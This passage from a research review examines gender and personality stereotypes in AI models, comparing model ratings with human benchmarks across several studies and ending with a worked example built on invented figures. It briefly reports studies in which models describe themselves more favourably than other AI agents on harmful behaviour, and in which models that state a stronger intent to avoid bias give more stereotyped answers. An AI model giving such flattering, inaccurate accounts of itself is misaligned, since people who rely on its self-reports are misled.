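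Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) analysed 1,344 images from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, including 192 of a "competent person" and 192 of a "warm person". According to a summary by the Bavarian research institute bidt, "competent person" produced significantly more men than women, and "warm person" produced almost the reverse ratio. The plain prompt "person" produced more women than men. Adding "competent" therefore reversed the majority, so a general tendency to produce men can't explain the result. We'd need to know whom people imagine when they read the same prompts to tell whether the images are more stereotyped than people's own ideas.

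Researchers have compared models with people on stories about animals, but they measured how often female characters appeared, not how warm or competent they were. Given the same prompts, models wrote fewer female characters than people did, according to ScienceAlert's *Virtually absent AI models practically erase female characters from kids stories*. Claude wrote the most of any model, but only 4% of its characters were female. Of GPT-5.1's characters, 65% were male.

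### Is the main character a man or a woman?

In *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes*, Dai, Ma and Wu (2025) gave people and models the same 12 scenarios and asked whether the main character in each was more likely to be a man or a woman. One scenario, in which the main character feels sad when seeing others cry, resembles the HEXACO item with the largest gender gap in Claude's Korean answers.

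The researchers recruited 626 people, about half of them Chinese and half Western. They also ran three versions of GPT, two of DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE-Bot, 100 times each in Chinese and in English. The models chose "woman" 91% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

These averages hide large differences between kinds of empathy. Dai and colleagues report regression coefficients, which we can combine with the two overall averages to recover approximate figures for each kind. (One coefficient seems to have lost its minus sign. As printed, it would have the models choosing "woman" more than 100% of the time, and with the sign restored the figures fit the published effect sizes.)

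| Share choosing "woman" | Western people | Models in English | Chinese people | Models in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling others' emotions | 76% | 99% | 58% | 95% |
| Paying attention to others' feelings | 46% | 96% | 49% | 84% |
| Comforting or helping | 48% | 91% | 52% | 79% |

Western participants linked women with emotional empathy (feeling others' emotions) but were split almost evenly on the other two kinds of empathy. This fits the research that Dai and colleagues cite, in which men and women differ mainly in emotional empathy. The models mostly chose "woman" for all three kinds.

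In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues told the same models to act as a man or a woman. The models chose "woman" 91% of the time when acting as women and 67% when acting as men. They had also chosen "woman" 91% of the time with no assigned identity, so the female persona seems to have changed little and the male persona seems to have weakened the stereotype. The researchers instead conclude that a female identity strengthens it. A model acting as a man may also have chosen "man" for the main character to match its assigned identity, which would lower the percentage without any change in what the model associates with women.

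The last experiment had no human judges. GPT-4o and DeepSeek ranked 16 university subjects for a student described as male, female or neither. In English, compared with using neither label, describing the student as male multiplied the odds of a higher ranking for subjects such as nursing and psychology by 0.29, and describing the student as female multiplied them by 1.19. In Chinese, describing the student as female had the larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.7.

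### Competent-looking faces

Models can also be compared with human judges on topics other than gender. People readily infer character from faces, though these inferences have little or no basis. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) tested whether models make the same mistake.

The researchers used computer-generated faces from earlier research. Psychologists had asked people to rate many faces, worked out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, and altered faces to have more or less of those features. The researchers showed GPT-4o two versions of a face and asked, for example, which person was more competent. Half of the questions about competence asked which person was more *incompetent*, so a habit of picking one kind of face regardless of the question would have cancelled out.

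In 74.9% of 4,590 trials across seven experiments, GPT-4o chose the face that human ratings predicted, compared with 50% by chance. For competence, the figure was 87.8%. GPT-4o also linked competent-looking faces with being hardworking and not careless, traits close to conscientiousness. It linked trustworthy-looking faces with being warm and not selfish, which are close to agreeableness.

Three newer models also took the competence test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the expected face 89.0% of the time, GPT-5 94.3% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 95.7%. When asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund or who should manage a pension, GPT-5 recommended the more competent-looking person in 97.0% of trials. The models were prompted to rely on instinct when uncertain, so they might be more cautious in ordinary use.

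The experiments didn't vary gender, but faces that people rate as more competent tend to look more masculine. Lehr and colleagues suggest that a model could therefore favour men because of their faces, even if it avoids saying that men are more competent.

Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face about 63% of the time. In the original study, people rated faces one at a time on a nine-point scale. Lehr and colleagues converted those ratings into estimated choices with Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, which treats the ratings of each face as a bell curve. The more two curves overlap, the closer the estimate is to 50%.

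The estimate may be too low. Some people give every face a high rating and others give every face a low one, which makes the curves overlap more. Someone who sees two faces side by side only has to choose between them, so these differences in how people use the scale wouldn't matter.

### The majority answer every time

Suppose 63% of people would choose face A over face B, and a model has learned this percentage. If it answers like a randomly chosen person, it will pick face A in 63% of trials. If it always gives the most common answer, it will pick face A in 100% of trials. The model looks far more biased than people in the second case, although it has learned the same thing about them in both cases.

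Lehr and colleagues leave open how much of GPT-4o's excess comes from stronger bias and how much from more uniform answers. We can estimate this roughly by calculating how many people would have to vote on each pair of faces for the majority to choose the expected face as often as GPT-4o does. The calculation assumes that people vote independently and that the estimated human figure applies to every pair in a given row.

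| Difference between the faces | People (estimated) | GPT-4o | Voters needed to match GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 60.4% | 70.0% | about 6 |
| 6 standard deviations | 64.0% | 98.0% | about 50 |
| All pairs | 62.7% | 87.8% | about 20 |

GPT-4o's overall result is what we'd expect from a vote among about 20 people who are no more biased than the average person. If uniform answers were the whole explanation, the number of voters would be about the same in every row, but it rises from 6 to 50. GPT-4o's choices depend much more on how different the faces are. People often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than more moderate ones, while GPT-4o consistently rated them as the most competent, so it wasn't following people's judgements on those faces.

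Lehr and colleagues' other comparison has the same ambiguity. When GPT-4o rated faces on the nine-point scale, the altered features explained 81% of the variation in its ratings, compared with 3.6% in people's. Disagreement among people counts as unexplained variation. If it accounted for all of the unexplained variation, averaging about 115 people's ratings of each face would raise the 3.6% to 81%. It would be better to compare how many points the ratings rise for each step in the features, because disagreement among raters doesn't change that number on average.

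The question in the empathy study has this problem. Someone who believes that 51% of people who feel sad when others cry are women should answer "woman" when asked whether such a person is "more likely a man or a woman", and so should someone who believes the figure is 99%. The models' 91% therefore shows how often they chose "woman", but not how large a difference they associate with gender.

If the models gave the majority's answer in each scenario, that could explain why 76% among Western participants became 99% in the models, but it can't easily explain the result for attention to others' feelings. Western participants chose "woman" 46% of the time on average across those four scenarios, so most of them must have chosen "man" in at least one. A model that followed the majority would therefore have chosen "woman" at most 75% of the time, but the models chose it 96% of the time. Sampling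 error leaves some doubt, because 46% is close to half.

The participants may also have hidden their views. Someone who has answered "woman" five times in a row may choose "man" next to avoid looking prejudiced. Lehr and colleagues raise a similar possibility for faces. If the participants did hide their views, the models' answers could be closer to what people believe than people's own answers are.

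Analysing Dai and colleagues' data by scenario and by person could show more. Scenarios in which most people chose "man" are the most informative, because a model that follows the majority should also choose "man", while a model with a stronger stereotype should still choose "woman". Individual scores would show whether the models' answers are unusual for one person. If many of the 626 participants chose "woman" in 11 or 12 of the 12 scenarios, the models' answers would be common among individuals, though far from the average.

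A new experiment could avoid the forced choice by asking how many out of 100 people who behave like the main character are women. If people's answers average 58 and a model's average 60, the model's uniform choices probably reflect an association no stronger than people's. If the model's answers averaged 90, they would exaggerate the difference, however much they varied. For faces, researchers could have people choose between the same pairs as the models, with each person judging each pair several times. This would separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

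## What the studies share, where they differ, and how to compare ratings fairly

The table sets the main experiments that looked for a gender gap side by side.

| Study | Who or what the model rates | Information in the prompt | Instrument | Human benchmark | What counts as bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | "Men" and "women" | The group's name | 16Personalities test | None | Any gap | GPT-4 rates women as more "feeling" |
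| Shrestha and colleagues | Links between trait words and gender words | A sentence with a blank | Lists of adjectives | Self-reports | A gap that explains at least 1% of the variation | RoBERTa-large favours women, BERT-large men |
| Choi and colleagues | A newly hired candidate | The candidate's sex | HEXACO, 100 items | Self-reports | Distance from the self-report gap | American chatbots rate women as more emotional |
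| Peters and Matz | 1,000 Facebook users | 200 posts each | One score per trait | The same users' self-reports | Unequal accuracy | Women rated as far more agreeable, with larger errors for men |
| de Winter and colleagues | 2,000 invented people | Age, gender, job, three phrases | BFI-10 | An earlier survey | Not defined | Women more agreeable and conscientious, hardly more neurotic |
| Ostrow and Lopez | Seven groups | A request for society's view | Words for warmth and competence | People's answers to the same question | Reproducing people's stereotypes | Two of three models rate women warmest, men most competent |
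| Dai and colleagues | The main character of a scenario | An empathic act or feeling | "Man or woman?" | People's answers to the same question | Choosing "woman" more often than people do | Models choose "woman" far more often |

When a model rates men and women clearly differently, it usually rates women as warmer or more emotional. BERT-large is the main exception. A weakness of all the studies is that none had people rate men and women on the same personality questionnaire as the model. Only the last two asked people the same question as the model, and neither used a full questionnaire.

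### Which disagreements are real

Two studies contradict each other only if they measured the same trait, with the same kind of rating and in the same units. Few of the apparent conflicts meet all three conditions.

The two results on agreeableness are easy to reconcile. Women's lead was large in GPT-4's ratings of Facebook users and small in the six chatbots' ratings of Candidate A, but the chatbots answered the HEXACO, on which men and women rate themselves almost equally agreeable.

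The results for neuroticism are harder to reconcile. GPT-4 rated women as hardly more neurotic than men, both on Facebook and among the invented people, while the American chatbots rated the female candidate as much more emotional. Some of this difference arises because emotionality also includes crying and attachment. Anxiety belongs to both traits, so it offers a closer comparison. In English, the anxiety gap in Choi and colleagues' data was 1.05 for GPT-5.2, 0.71 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini, in units of each model's own run-to-run spread. All three are clearly above zero, so the extra content of emotionality can't explain the whole difference. The posts and biographies may have given GPT-4 information besides gender to use in its ratings, and GPT-5.2 is also about two years newer than GPT-4. No experiment has separated these explanations.

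Other conflicts arise because the studies use different units. Ostrow and Lopez measured stereotypes in points on a scale, and their models seemed to hold weaker stereotypes than people do. Dai and colleagues counted forced choices, and their models seemed to hold much stronger stereotypes than people do. A model with a mild association could produce both results.

Models within one study received the same prompt and items, so neither can explain why their ratings disagree. The East Asian chatbots' anxiety gaps, for example, were between −0.08 and 0.07 in every language, while GPT's was 1.05. It is unclear whether such models have different associations between gender and personality or different habits in answering questionnaires.

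### Agreeing with the statement, whatever it is

Models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted, according to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). To measure how much such habits matter, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire about themselves. They compared the answers with those of 20,993 people, using this equation:

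answer = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + response bias + noise

The sign is plus for forward items and minus for reversed ones. For example, a respondent whose neuroticism is 4 on a five-point scale would, without any bias, answer 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A response bias of 0.5 raises these answers to 4.5 and 2.5. Adding half the difference between the two answers to the midpoint of 3 recovers the trait score of 4. Subtracting the midpoint from their average recovers the bias of 0.5.

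If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who give high answers to forward items will give low answers to reversed items. The correlation between the two was negative in people, from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait, but positive in models, from 0.61 to 0.81. Response bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the variation, or 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Five small or mid-sized open-weight models gave the same number to every item. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open-weight ones but still more biased than the average person.

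These percentages describe differences between models, so they can be high simply because the models' trait scores barely differ. That seems likely, because Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues tested 244 models in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026) and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in Big Five scores.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concluded that models have coherent and relatively stable profiles, and *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests gave stable information about each model. But Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable too, so a model can return the same profile every time without having the traits it describes.

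A gender gap within one model is a different matter. If the model agrees just as readily with statements about women as with statements about men, the bias is the same in both ratings and disappears when we subtract one from the other. Only a difference in bias can distort the gap. From Meyer and colleagues' equation, we can work out by how much:

gap in scores = gap in the trait + (1 − 2 × share of reversed items) × (bias for women − bias for men)

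A difference in bias changes the measured gap by its full amount when no items are reversed, and not at all when half are. RoBERTa-large probably had such a difference, because its agreeableness gap disappeared when Shrestha and colleagues added words with the opposite meaning.

Choi and colleagues published Claude's Korean answers item by item, so we can run the same check on the largest gap in their audit. Assuming that forward and reversed items are equally easy to agree with, we calculate that Claude leaned towards agreement by 0.30 points for the female candidate and 0.29 for the male one. The gap between the candidates was 0.42 points on the nine forward items and 0.40 on the seven reversed ones. Claude therefore tended to agree even when rating somebody else, but this tendency almost completely cancelled out when we compared the two candidates.

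### Option order and wording

A model's preference for certain answer positions or numbers also cancels out if it shifts both ratings equally. Shuffling the options, as Rao's and Choi's teams did, stops the preference from pushing the averages in one direction. Reversing the scale for every item is less useful. When Meyer and colleagues tried it, the models' apparent consistency still depended on how many items were reversed. They suggest, but haven't tested, reversing the scale for only half the items.

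Shuffling the answer options doesn't fix the ratings when a model picks an option by its position instead of answering the item. Suppose a model picks the first option on 30% of items, regardless of what they say. Shuffling spreads those answers evenly over the scale, but they contain no information about gender, so a gap of 0.40 points between the ratings of men and women shrinks to 0.28. The model will therefore look fairer than one with the same associations that answers every item based on its content.

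Wording can change the gap itself, as it did for BERT-large when the sentences contained the word "personality". Subtraction can't remove this effect, so the only remedy is to use several wordings and report how much the gap varies.

### Flattering answers

People tend to describe themselves favourably, and models do too. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's scores depended heavily on how many questions it saw at once:

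| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The likely reason is that a batch of questions reveals that they come from a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as asking five questions together. Paraphrasing the items and changing their order made little difference, but reversing the wording of every item cut the average shift from about 1.2 standard deviations to 0.54. A tendency to agree with items may therefore explain part of the shift, but not all of it.

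The researchers ran these tests in 2023, and current models may shift by more or less, but the fault hasn't gone away. Zierahn and colleagues found that models scored higher on desirable traits after developers had trained them to follow instructions.

An average shift of 1.2 standard deviations is at least twice the largest gender gap usually found on the Big Five. A shift that large would invalidate a comparison between a model's score for women and women's average self-rating, but it wouldn't change the gap between women and men if the model shifted both groups' scores equally toward the desirable end.

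Some of the flattery probably doesn't carry over to ratings of other people. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in harmful ways, then asked the same about capable AI agents in general. The models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. These were predictions of behaviour rather than personality ratings, but the gap suggests that part of the bias depends on the model judging itself.

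Persona prompts may bring back self-report bias, since a model answering as a woman has to imitate how people describe themselves. *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models' Representations* (Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn, 2026), a short conference report, found that models reproduce people's habit of rating themselves more favourably than others, but exaggerate it. Changing the prompt and supplying real human data corrected this. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention gender. Still, comparing a model's first-person answers for women with its third-person answers for men would mix this exaggeration into the gender gap.

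Flattery triggered by the gender word itself can't cancel out when ratings of men and women are compared. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave people and eleven open-weight models the same short descriptions of job applicants, would-be tenants and others, varying several details at random. The models were less likely to hire men than women, and they rated men up to 0.26 points lower on a seven-point scale of how close they could feel to someone. Gender made no significant difference to people's answers on either measure.

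Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger the polite answers that models learn in training. Their rental experiment supports this for trans people but not for women. Human participants rated trans people about 0.2 points below other men on a five-point scale, while most of the trained models rated them higher. For women, we averaged the published figures and found that instruction-trained models rated women 0.05 points above men, versions without that training 0.07 points, and people 0.09 points. If training had taught the models to favour women in this experiment, the trained versions should have a larger gap than the untrained ones.

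If a model rates women too favorably, their lead on desirable traits will grow and their lead in neuroticism will shrink, as roughly happened in GPT-4's ratings of the Facebook users. This pattern may also be a single bias counted several times, because Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits almost merged into one in the models' answers, with correlations of at least 0.92. If the same happens when models rate other people, women's leads on four traits would not be evidence of four separate biases.

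A model's polite questionnaire answers are also poor predictors of what it will do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared 11 models' self-descriptions with their behaviour in four tasks, and Big Five scores did not predict behaviour in any of them. Questions about specific intentions predicted behaviour better, except in a test of implicit bias, where models that expressed a stronger intention to judge without bias gave *more* stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −0.59. An employer would still have to test directly whether a model's ratings of women predict how it treats female applicants.

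### Change with language

If a model rates every item higher in Korean than in English, the shift cancels when the researcher compares men and women within one language. A translation that makes an item more typical of one gender creates a difference that doesn't cancel. Wording alone can't explain every change between languages, though, because models can respond differently to the same translation. On Choi and colleagues' anxiety items, GPT's gender gap fell from 1.05 in English to 0.30 in Korean, while Claude's rose from 0.71 to 1.34. Claude's answers varied less in Korean, which inflates its figure, but probably not by enough to account for the rise.

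*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* recommends treating language as an experimental condition and reporting the uncertainty for each language separately. Comparing gender gaps this way also requires a human benchmark in each language.

### A fair comparison, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model exaggerates the difference people see between men's and women's neuroticism. The figures below are invented.

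1. **Choose a benchmark of the same kind as the rating.** The model will rate "women" and "men" in general, so the benchmark has to be people's group ratings. The researcher recruits 800 people, of whom 400 rate women and 400 rate men. For a model that reads someone's posts, the benchmark would be people who had read the same posts. If the purpose is hiring, observer reports have another advantage, because they often predict job performance better than self-reports do, as *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) notes.

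2. **Use the same items and scale.** People and model rate the same 12 statements from 1 to 5. There are two statements for each of the six facets of neuroticism, one forward and one reversed. The instructions name the same country and age group for both.

3. **Vary the wording.** The researcher writes six versions of the prompt, shuffles the answer options, and runs each version 50 times for each gender. The sample size for judging uncertainty is six, not 600, because more runs of one prompt only tell us more about that prompt. It's also better to report each model separately, because an average of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, for example, would have hidden two opposite gaps.

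4. **Express every gap in human standard deviations.** Another 1,000 people, half of them women, answer the items about themselves. Their standard deviation within each gender is 0.70, so the researcher divides all the gaps by 0.70. The spread of the model's repeated answers plays no part in this step.

5. **Calculate the uncertainty on both sides.** For people, it depends on how many took part and how much they disagreed. For the model, it depends on how much the gap varied between the six prompts, which was from 0.30 to 0.44 points.

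| | Women | Men | Gap in points | Gap in human standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's group ratings | 3.10 | 2.89 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| Model's group ratings | 3.32 | 2.95 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.60 |
| People's self-reports | 2.98 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

The model's gap is 0.23 standard deviations larger than the one in people's group ratings. Squaring the half-widths of the two intervals (0.12 and 0.07), adding the squares and taking the square root gives a margin of error of 0.14 for that difference. The true difference is therefore probably between 0.09 and 0.37, so the model exaggerates the gap people believe exists.

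The same model's gap is only 0.13 larger than the gap in self-reports, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.27. Because that interval includes zero, a researcher who compared the model only with self-reports could not have shown that its gap was exaggerated.

The gap was 0.39 points on the forward items and 0.35 on the reversed ones, so a tendency to agree with statements about women explains very little of it.

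6. **Compare the facets as well as the total.** Here are the gaps in points:

| Facet | People's group ratings | Model's group ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Anger | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Depression | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Self-consciousness | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Vulnerability | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Vulnerability and depression account for about three-fifths of the model's excess, while its gap for self-consciousness is almost exactly right. The two columns correlate at 0.81, but with only six facets, a correlation has to be about that high to rule out chance with 95% confidence. To find out whether the model has the pattern of differences between men and women right and only their size wrong, the researcher would need to repeat the comparison over all 30 Big Five facets.
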